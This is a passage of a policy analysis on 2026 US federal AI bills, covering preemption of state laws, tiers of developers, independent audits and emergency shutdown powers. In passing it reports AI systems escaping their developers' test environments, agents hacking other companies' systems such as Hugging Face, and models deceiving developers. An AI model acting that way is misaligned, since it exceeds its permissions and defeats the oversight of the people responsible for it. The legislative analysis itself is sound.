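A state could try to get around the clause by wording a rule about training as a rule about products. Bullock thinks courts would probably stop this. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so he compares it with two phrases that courts know. "Relating to" is much broader and would displace any state law with a connection to AI. "Expressly regulates", used in the CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law on commercial email, displaces a state law only if the law's text names the forbidden subject. Bullock places the draft's wording between the two and argues that courts could apply it to laws that have the effect of regulating development.

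Bullock's main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from regulating the operation of slaughterhouses, and California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The Supreme Court held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" and that federal law therefore preempted it. The Court reasoned that otherwise a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in any other way. He infers that the draft would probably displace a state law whose main function was to regulate development, or one that companies could realistically comply with only by changing how they develop models.

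The case is good evidence that courts would look past a misleading label, but weaker evidence that they would find every law that requires retraining preempted. Bullock acknowledges that the meat statute's preemption language was broader. The draft also expressly protects state laws on offering AI products, which would give a state a stronger argument than California had. Out of Control, which also reads the word "model" narrowly, doubts that a law on AI products would "specifically" regulate model development just because it made some model changes necessary.

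### The sponsors' narrower reading

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, presents the clause as narrow. It lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize", and separately names two California laws the draft would preempt, one only in part. Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. In either case, the state could no longer enforce its own version.

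Representative Jay Obernolte's office says that generally applicable laws on civil rights, labor, privacy and child sexual abuse material would survive preemption. In the office's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, likewise said that states would keep their ability to protect children. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper also expected laws on companion chatbots to remain in force.

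One of the office's examples suggests the clause may be broader. The office expects the draft to preempt part of SB 942, a California law that requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The draft would replace that mandate with voluntary standards. Companies can often add a watermark after the model has produced an image, so if part of this law counts as regulating model development, other rules that companies can satisfy without retraining might count too.

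Bullock suggests that the sponsors amend the clause if they think it displaces only the frontier laws. He expects that most of the AI safety community and some other opponents, such as child safety advocates, would then support the bill or become neutral. Without an amendment, a court would interpret the statute's words and would not be bound by a sponsor's explanatory document.

### Four laws under the clause

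The draft would displace most of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, under either reading. SB 53 governs how companies evaluate models and decide whether to release them, which the draft defines as part of development. California might still argue that it could require reports of incidents involving models already in use, since those incidents occur after deployment. The draft includes federal counterparts to most of the provisions the state would lose.

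California's AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of the data used to train their models. Bullock, Out of Control and Trahan's office all expect the draft to preempt at least part of it. The federal transparency report doesn't have to include anything about training data, so the summaries would have no federal counterpart. Trahan's office objects that AB 2013 covers start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. That is a reason to exempt small developers, but not to let the largest ones stop publishing the summaries.

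Texas's AI law, TRAIGA, prohibits developing an AI system that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct, or developing one with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt these rules. Out of Control replies that they regulate systems rather than models, and that Texas's attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. This reply is strong when someone builds an abusive chatbot by giving instructions to an existing model, but weaker when someone fine-tunes a model for that purpose, because the draft treats fine-tuning as development. Bullock's "almost certainly" therefore seems too strong for the Texas rules as a whole.

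Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which Bullock cites as a law that might be at risk, is a poor example because it requires disclosures, procedures for suicidal users and protections for minors, none of which requires retraining a model. The act also states that it does not make model developers liable for an operator's violations. A harder case would be a law that companies could satisfy only by retraining, such as one forbidding them to offer minors a chatbot whose underlying model can encourage self-harm, even when filters block those answers.

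This hypothetical law would survive if a court judged it by its text, which regulates the offering of a product. But in effect, it would require a company such as OpenAI, which trains the models behind its own chatbot, to train them differently. That resembles the command to slaughterhouses. The comparison is weaker for an operator that licenses a model from someone else, because it could comply by choosing a different one. A court could reasonably decide either way, and companies and states wouldn't know the answer until it did.

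| State law | Judged by its text | Judged by its effect | Federal counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Mostly displaced | Mostly displaced | For most duties |
| AB 2013 | Displaced at least in part | Displaced at least in part | None |
| TRAIGA's bans on abusive systems | Mostly survive | Displaced at least for fine-tuning | None |
| Chatbot law requiring retraining | Survives | Probably displaced | None |

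Only SB 53 comes close to a one-to-one exchange. Bullock is more concerned about laws states have not yet written. He expects states to pass stronger measures between 2027 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny, and the clause would block any that regulate development.

### Objections to preemption

Opposition to the draft was mainly about preemption. On June 18, more than 130 organizations, including Common Cause and the service workers' union SEIU, asked congressional leaders to reject it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). In their letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), the groups called some provisions worthwhile, including transparency for the largest developers, but argued that Congress could pass those on their own merits. They wanted national rules to be a floor that states could build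 on, as Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026) explains.

ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) makes the most detailed case for why groups outside AI safety should care about a clause on model development. It argues that many protections for workers, children and artists must apply to developers, because only developers control the training data and weights. For example, if a hiring model discriminates by race, the evidence may exist only in the developer's records.

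This overstates what states would lose. People could still sue under ordinary civil rights law, and courts can order companies to produce records. But a state might be unable to require developers to keep those records or test for bias before releasing a model. ARI also thinks developers can comply with rules against chatbots encouraging suicide only by training models differently, but Idaho's law contradicts this.

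State lawmakers worried about losing power to Congress, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* reports that the labor federation AFL-CIO and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge also criticized the preemption clause.

### Objections to the federal duties

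Some critics of preemption also thought the federal duties were too weak to justify it. ARI said the draft contained no substantive requirements for model safety. The draft did not clearly impose any on developers, though the Commerce Department's rules might have added some. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He thought the states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

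The co-chairs of the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, opposed the draft within hours. In their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), they said it did not "meet the enormity of the moment", but didn't mention preemption or any other provision. Their wording suggests they wanted stronger federal action, but it doesn't show whether they would have accepted preemption in return.

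Bullock thought this criticism was misguided because nobody had introduced a stronger frontier safety framework. The draft incorporated bills by Lieu and Foushee, according to DLA Piper. A month later, in an interview posted by his office, Lieu praised Obernolte and Trahan for putting a draft forward.

Industry's objections were to the draft's duties, such as the audits NetChoice complained about. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the draft. The White House had also been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Strengthening the duties to satisfy safety groups would therefore have made the draft less acceptable to some of the people who wanted preemption.

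The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers doubted the draft could get out of committee. Bullock thought the preemption clause would make the law harmful on balance, despite the strength of its federal provisions. He wanted Congress to pass a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

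## The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Seven weeks after releasing the June draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with two co-sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still trades federal duties for preemption, but on different terms. States would permanently lose power over three subjects, whereas the draft would have taken away their power over all of model development for three years. The Commerce Department would also gain the power to shut down a model.

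The sponsors again argued for a single national standard. Representative Houchin also pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and said such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September.

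### Three tiers of developer

The bill sorts developers by computing power, revenue and AI spending. A company in a higher tier also owes everything the lower tiers owe.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Frontier AI framework; yearly compliance audit; regular reports on in-house use; registration |
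| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The lowest tier has no revenue test, so it covers the well-funded laboratories without products that the June draft exempted. These developers would have 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft, to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A theft of model weights counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, as it did in June. So does a loss of control, which the bill doesn't define, though an escape like the one Houchin described would probably qualify. The bill restores the state provision on models that deceive their developers but drops the June requirement to report any failure of a model's safeguards.

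The transparency reports could contain little information at this tier. They must describe any risk assessments the developer carried out under its frontier AI framework, but only large developers must have a framework. A smaller developer could therefore list its model's languages, uses and restrictions, and have no assessment to report.

A large developer's framework would have to cover much the same subjects as the state versions. Each year an outside auditor would check whether the company had substantially followed it, and the company would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit. Neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the results. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the Under Secretary, the company would also send a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models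 it used in-house. To develop or operate a frontier model, it would have to register, disclose its main owners and pay a fee. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a registration, so this is not a licensing system.

Very large developers would also hire an IVO, which would judge whether their safeguards were good enough and report at least every six months. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the two kinds of review to grading an essay. The compliance auditor checks that the student answered the question, and the IVO judges whether the argument is sound.

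A developer that earned $300 million and spent $2 billion on AI over the past 36 months would be a large developer under the July bill. It would owe a framework, a yearly audit, reports on in-house use and registration. It would not need an IVO, so no outsider would have to judge whether its framework was adequate. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan set its large-developer threshold at $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so the same company would have owed at most transparency and incident reports. The three state laws would exempt it from their framework requirements for the same reason.

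A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier, so one that meets only one of them stays out. King points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and still escape IVO assessment. It would stay in the lowest tier. If it released no model, it would never owe a transparency report, and its only regular duty would be to report incidents. Ball's 2025 bill, which used spending alone, would have required a framework from it. King wants meeting either test to be enough to place a company in the very large tier.

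The other gap affects companies with high revenue and modest AI spending. A company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $700 million on AI in three years must publish a framework under California law, but would not be a large developer under the July bill. If the bill displaced California's requirement, the company would no longer have to publish one. Classifying a company as a large developer if it met either test would close this gap, but would also include almost any frontier developer with $50 million in revenue over three years.

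### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

An IVO would assess whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill keeps the June definition, under which a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Suppose a developer expects a model to produce $100 billion in benefits and estimates a 5% chance that it will cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer chose not to install a cheap safeguard that would halve the risk. Negligence law is stricter in this respect, because liability generally depends on whether someone failed to take a precaution that cost less than the harm it would have prevented. The bill also doesn't specify how to value deaths or whether a company may count its own profits as benefits.

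ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that AI companies would make this cost-benefit judgment first, despite their strong incentive to release risky systems. It is right about the order, because no IVO or government official would have to approve a model before its release. An IVO would have continuing access to the company and could report that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, but the public might already be using the model by then.

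ARI's description may even overstate what the bill requires. The test appears in the IVO's instructions and in the rules for licensing IVOs, but no provision requires developers to meet it. Developers set their own risk thresholds in their frameworks and use those thresholds to decide whether to release a model. Below the top tier, the bill doesn't require anyone to weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

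If an IVO found a very large developer's safeguards inadequate, it would recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The developer could be fined for withholding records or for not responding, but not simply for leaving the safeguards inadequate. Bullock criticized the June draft for the same gap.

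The July bill does put more pressure on a company that ignores its IVO. The company would have to publish a redacted copy of the assessment, which would have gone only to officials under the June draft. A bad assessment could embarrass the company and help anyone who later sues it. A separate emergency power would apply if the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or in-house use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover all three tiers. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. No one would have a similar duty for smaller developers, though the Secretary could act on an incident report or other information.

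The threshold may be lower than the word "imminent" implies. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Under a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the harm could be years away. A court might still give weight to the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. Suppose the Secretary serves an order on March 1. The developer has ten days to ask for an expedited hearing, at which the department must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer asks on March 11, the Secretary must decide by April 10. The provisional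 order lapses after 45 days, on April 15, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order.

A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but would need a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary would have to lift an order once its stated conditions were met or the imminent risk had passed.

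Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review a final order, and it could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The developer could then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it. The Secretary could therefore shut down a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without any court deciding whether the evidence justified the shutdown. But the bill bars a second provisional order on the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed.

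Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so willfully could face up to ten years in prison. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid it by fine-tuning a copy. An order would have much less effect on a model whose weights people had already downloaded, because it would bind the developer and those working with it, not independent users.

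The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Other statutes could authorize such a restriction only if they expressly referred to this section, and a company could sue to stop one.

This would give developers some of the protection they lacked in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5. But the bar depends on the government's reason for acting. Officials could say, for example, that they were restricting a model to deny a foreign rival a military advantage, and argue that this was a separate ground from catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to convince a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. The government would have an incentive to give another reason for restricting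 a dangerous model, since export controls have no 45-day limit.

### The preemption clause

Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers with respect to three subjects:

- **Transparency:** a developer's disclosure of how it manages catastrophic risks, the results of its tests for them, or facts about a model that relate to them.
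- **Outside review:** audits, assessments and certifications of a developer's work on catastrophic risk by anyone other than the developer.
- **Incident reporting:** a developer's reports to government about safety or security incidents, or about other events that bear on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm.

This is close to Bullock's one-to-one preemption because the bill supplies federal rules on all three subjects. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and closely related state laws.

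Section 9 also has four exemptions. States could enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. They could regulate companies and people who use or deploy AI, as long as the rules imposed no substantive duties on developers over how they develop, train, evaluate or release models. They could pass laws specifically protecting minors from the harms of using AI. And they could set rules for their own purchase and use of AI.

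| Type of state law | Likely result | Federal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Mostly displaced, but whistleblower protection survives | For most displaced duties |
| License based on catastrophic risk | Probably displaced | None before release; emergency orders for imminent risks |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | Probably survives | None |
| Child-safety rules for chatbots | Survive | None |

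#### SB 53

California's transparency and incident reports clearly fall within the listed subjects, but the word "new" makes it uncertain whether the clause would preempt them. "New" could refer to obligations that states create after the federal law passes, which would spare SB 53 because it is already in force. It could also cover any special duty that ordinary law did not already impose, whenever the state created it. King, who supports the bill, describes the clause as displacing "new state rules", which fits the first reading better.

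The sponsors clearly intended the second reading, and a court would probably take that into account. But their summary is not part of the statute, and California would have a serious argument based on the text. Ball's 2025 bill used the same phrase and left the same question open. The sponsors could settle the question by deleting "new" or by naming the state laws they meant.

Parts of SB 53 might survive even on the sponsors' reading. Its whistleblower provisions protect employees and do not require a developer to disclose or report anything about its models. Its requirement that a company follow its own framework is a closer case. The first listed subject is the disclosure of safety practices, which is different from a duty to carry them out, but a developer would argue that the words "with respect to" should cover a duty so closely tied to the published document.

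#### A state licensing law

The FRONTIER Act would probably preempt a state law that barred a company from releasing a frontier model until a state agency had found its catastrophic risk acceptable. The second subject expressly includes requirements to obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" before release, if they relate to reducing catastrophic risk.

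The state could argue that this subject covers only reviews by a "person" other than the developer, and courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include a government. But the reference to approval would make little sense if it excluded the government approvals that licensing normally involves. The federal bill has no licensing requirement, so states would lose the power to require licenses without a federal requirement to replace it.

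A simple ban might be more likely to survive preemption. New York's original proposal to prohibit the release of models that posed unreasonable risks would not have required disclosure, outside review or incident reports. Read literally, section 9 would not preempt such a law, but it would preempt a licensing system that let companies release models after approval. Ball's list of subjects had the same weakness.

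A developer could still argue that the ban conflicted with the federal scheme as a whole, because the bill has no general savings clause to rule out implied preemption. Its four exemptions limit only section 9, so they would not settle whether another part of the bill implicitly preempted a state law.

#### A state liability law

A state law that made developers pay for catastrophic harm their models caused, even if they had been careful, would probably survive section 9. Although it would target AI developers and would not qualify as generally applicable, it would apply after the harm and would not require a company to disclose, audit or report anything.

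The result would be less certain if the law made a company liable for failing to warn the public about a catastrophic risk. Such liability would in effect require disclosure, and the Supreme Court has held that "requirement" in some preemption statutes includes tort duties. The July bill also drops the June draft's express protection for common-law remedies, although its exemption for generally applicable laws should protect ordinary negligence suits.

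Another section of the bill does override state liability law, but only for IVOs. Someone injured in a catastrophe could not sue a licensed IVO that had assessed the model, except in federal court for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

#### A child-safety law

The third exemption protects state laws on minors even if they apply to developers. It lists sexually explicit content, content that promotes self-harm, age checks and parental controls. A law on chatbots for minors would survive even if companies could comply only by retraining a model, whereas the June draft might well have preempted it.

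State laws that also protect adults are less certain to survive preemption. Suppose a state required developers to report every case in which a chatbot had encouraged a user to commit suicide. The exemption would protect the requirement for minors, but a developer could argue that it is preempted for adults because each case is a "safety incident". The developer could make this argument because the first part of the incident-reporting subject is not limited to catastrophic harm or to frontier models.

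ARI warned that drafting problems could extend the clause to laws on AI safety for patients and consumers, and this wording supports the concern. A state rule requiring the maker of a medical AI model to report patient injuries could raise the same question. The subject's heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", gives a court some reason to read it narrowly. Limiting the subject to incidents involving catastrophic risk would remove the doubt.

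### What changed from June

The states' biggest gain is that laws unrelated to catastrophic risk are now mostly safe from preemption. California's requirement for training data summaries and Texas's bans on abusive AI systems would survive, because neither requires outside review, incident reports or disclosures about catastrophic risk. Colorado's replacement for its AI Act and some California privacy rules on automated decisions, which Bullock had also expected the June draft to displace, are likewise unrelated to catastrophic risk.

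Safety advocates gained the emergency power, the faster incident reports and coverage of developers with little revenue, but gave up parts of the June draft. Some companies that would have needed an IVO under that draft would now face only a compliance audit. The bill also drops the draft's whistleblower protection. Employees, like any member of the public, could confidentially report a critical safety incident, but they would have to rely on other laws if their employer retaliated.

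The July bill drops the June draft's sunset, making both the preemption and the federal duties permanent. ARI objects that the bill would permanently restrict the states. Permanent preemption does less harm when it covers three subjects than when it covers all model development, and companies could not wait for the federal duties to expire. But states have made the most progress on these three subjects, and under this bill no state could go further on them unless Congress changed the law.

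A permanent clause also makes timing and court challenges more important. Preemption would begin on enactment, before the framework and audit requirements took effect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in *What They're Saying* from Rep. Trahan's office, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

The replacements could also fail in court. Andreessen Horowitz has argued that the Constitution may not allow some compelled disclosures. If a court agreed and struck down the federal transparency rules, it would normally leave the rest of the statute in force. States would still be barred from requiring those disclosures, with no sunset to restore their power. The bill could prevent this by ending preemption on any subject for which a court had blocked the federal rules.

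## The late-2026 bills that leave stronger state laws in place

Representative Trahan dropped preemption four months after co-sponsoring it. On November 19, 2026, she released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal floor and let states keep or pass stronger laws. The same day, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, followed on December 3 with the MONITOR Act. Under all three, developers would have federal duties and still have to obey any stricter state law.

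### From July to December

Through the summer, members of Congress mostly tried to strengthen the July bill without changing its preemption clause. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He pushed for a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Trahan and Beyer then led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act at once, according to a September 16 announcement, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

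Senate negotiators were working on a similar trade with tougher federal terms. Their draft would have put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. So in mid-September, the main bipartisan efforts in both chambers still included preemption.

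These bills had many competitors. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by then, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill for an AI kill switch, Senator Josh Hawley had a safety bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. The Senate had no timetable for voting on any of the three, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

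In October, Democrats began to propose their own plans. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that on October 7 Senator Cantwell published a framework on catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Two days later, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, described the party as preparing to govern, since it looked increasingly likely to win both chambers in November. The party won both, and all three floor bills came out after the election.

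### The revised FRONTIER Act

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill replaces section 9, the July bill's preemption clause, with a federal floor. Trahan first published a section-by-section summary of the revised bill, with the full text to follow, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service.

Much of the bill's federal provisions resemble the July bill. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations of advanced models by IVOs, and the government could block a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

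The main addition is a new category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement. The July definition doesn't fit this risk well because it requires a foreseeable risk of mass harm from a single incident. A company that handed most of its research over to AI might cause no such incident for a long time, even as it became harder to supervise. If the revised bill applies its definition the way the July bill did, companies would have to cover self-improvement in their safety frameworks, and the government might be able to issue an emergency order over it.

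Representative Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by December 4, though Trahan said the two were still talking. Judging from his record, the most likely reason is that the bill lacks a preemption clause, which he had sought from the partnership. It is unclear whether Trahan lost her Republican partner by dropping preemption or dropped it because she had already lost him.

### The MONITOR Act

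Schiff's bill would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the July bill, the government could intervene only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Licensing would shift the burden of proof from the government to the developer, because an official who was unsure about a model could withhold approval.

IVOs would do the evaluating, as in Trahan's bill. Senator Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas in the debate in a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He wanted a law to require them at every company, because Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and he thought that had failed.

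Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act, like the other two bills, would not preempt stronger state laws. Because the Act combines licensing with a federal floor, a company could win federal approval for a model and still be unable to release it in a state with a stricter test. In practice, the strictest large state could decide which models are released nationwide. The argument for a single rulebook is therefore stronger for licensing than for disclosure, since a company can usually satisfy every state's disclosure rules by publishing the most detailed document that any of them requires.

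### The SAFE AI Act

The House outline is the most demanding of the three and, as of December 4, the only one with sponsors from both parties. Hashim and colleagues describe its main provisions:

- Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them in-house.
- Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
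- Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.
- CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities, or limit the inputs to developing them, and could require a specified level of human oversight.

The last power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The June draft and the July bill left an enforcement gap when an IVO found a company's safeguards inadequate, and the binding standards would fill it. Government testers would not depend on developers for their pay, although the government would have to hire enough of them.

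On state law, Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking expert advice on the text and working with the responsible committees.

Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is delay. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, government evaluators would not begin work until September 2028. The delay would do more harm in a bill with preemption, such as the July bill. If the bill set only a federal floor, California's disclosure law would stay in force during the delay, and Illinois's audit requirement would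 begin on schedule in January 2028.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| First published | Summary, November 19 | December 3 | Outline, November 19 |
| Who evaluates models | IVOs | IVOs | Government staff inside companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Approval required | Binding standards; Secretary can block a model |
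| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

### What a floor would mean for California

A day earlier, a report commissioned by California Governor Newsom had proposed measures that a state might adopt under these bills: independent monitors inside AI laboratories, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and authority to cap recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford.

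The June draft would have blocked the cap, because a limit on how companies use AI to build AI regulates development. The July bill's effect is less clear. Read literally, section 9 would leave the cap in place, because the cap is not a rule about disclosure, outside review or incident reports. But California would have lost the power to make companies report on their compliance or admit monitors, so even if the cap survived, the state would have had no good way to enforce it.

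A floor would let California adopt both the cap and the monitors, but some disputes would remain because some state rules are neither stronger nor weaker than the federal ones. If federal evaluators and California's monitors tested for the same danger by different methods, a developer might argue that the state was duplicating the federal system without adding protection. A clause that preserves any additional state requirement would protect the monitors, but if it preserved only "stronger" requirements, a court would have to compare the two methods.

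### Why the sponsors left state laws alone

Jacobs and Maloy gave the clearest reasons on record for leaving stronger state laws in place. Jacobs wanted states to be able to adopt stronger protections, and Maloy wanted her own state to have room to act. Republican senators took a similar position when they defended their own states' AI laws against the 2025 moratorium. Maloy's sponsorship also shows that a federal floor can attract some Republican support, though one sponsor is weak evidence of how the party would vote.

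The summer's AI incidents contributed to the demand for legislation, but they don't explain the change on state law. Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer also cited recent incidents. However, Representative Houchin used one incident to argue for the July bill, including its preemption of state laws, and Subramanyam wanted to respond to another by amending that bill. The Senate draft, which would have displaced state laws, came after both incidents. The incidents didn't produce quick action either. Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, published on September 4, that the Senate was still on its August recess as news broke of another group of OpenAI agents hacking a website.

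Opposition to preemption is more directly relevant to the change. In June, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained to the Washington Examiner that the Obernolte-Trahan draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". ARI had campaigned against preemption in Trahan's home state, and leading House Democrats on AI had rejected the draft within hours. Jacobs's phrase in November was nearly the reverse of Haworth's. Yet Trahan had faced most of this pressure before July and still put her name to a bill with narrower preemption, so opposition alone doesn't explain why she changed course in November.

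The election may explain the timing. In July, Republicans controlled the House, so Trahan needed their support to move any bill. After the midterms, she could expect a Democratic majority in January and had less reason to make concessions to Obernolte before then. This explanation is inferred from the dates, and the sponsors have not given it as their reason. It also doesn't explain why Maloy, a Republican, supported a floor just as her party was losing control of the House.

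Public opinion is harder to connect with the change. A poll that Transformer published in early December, after Trahan had revised her bill, found that voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. In an op-ed for the same series, Trahan argued that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails voters were asking for. The op-ed is good evidence that she thinks regulation is popular, but people can want stronger rules without caring whether Congress or a state legislature writes them.

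The evidence suggests that opposition made preemption harder for Democrats to support, and the election gave them less need to accept it. The incidents probably explain the strength of the new federal powers better than they explain why the bills leave stronger state laws in place.

### Whether preemption is still alive

The leading bills no longer include preemption, but some in Congress are still pursuing it. The most important remaining effort is a bill that Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were reportedly negotiating. It appears to be the Senate draft that Reuters described. In early September, senators thought they might introduce a bipartisan safety bill within a week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). A month later, Hashim and Irwin thought the Thune-Klobuchar bill was still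 far from a deal.

Some Democrats feared in October that Republicans would push through a bill in the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress. Hashim and Irwin named the Thune-Klobuchar bill and the July FRONTIER Act as candidates. The July bill was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, had just said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". His support could help a bill with emergency powers, but it doesn't show that he would bring this one to a vote. Trahan's revision makes it harder for Republicans to present the July text as a bipartisan agreement.

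Hashim, Irwin and Ford thought that the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act both had a chance, but that federal legislation was unlikely within a few months. From January, Democrats will decide which bills come to a vote, but they will still need President Trump's signature and Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster. Republicans' obvious request in return is preemption, so a bill that leaves stronger state laws in place may turn out to be the Democrats' opening position. Developers might also settle for limits on the government's emergency powers, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors have already promised due process.

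Any such bargain will probably need a new bill, because H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress on January 3, 2027. Obernolte would have to reintroduce it as a member of the minority.

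## Whether disclosure rules reduce catastrophic risk

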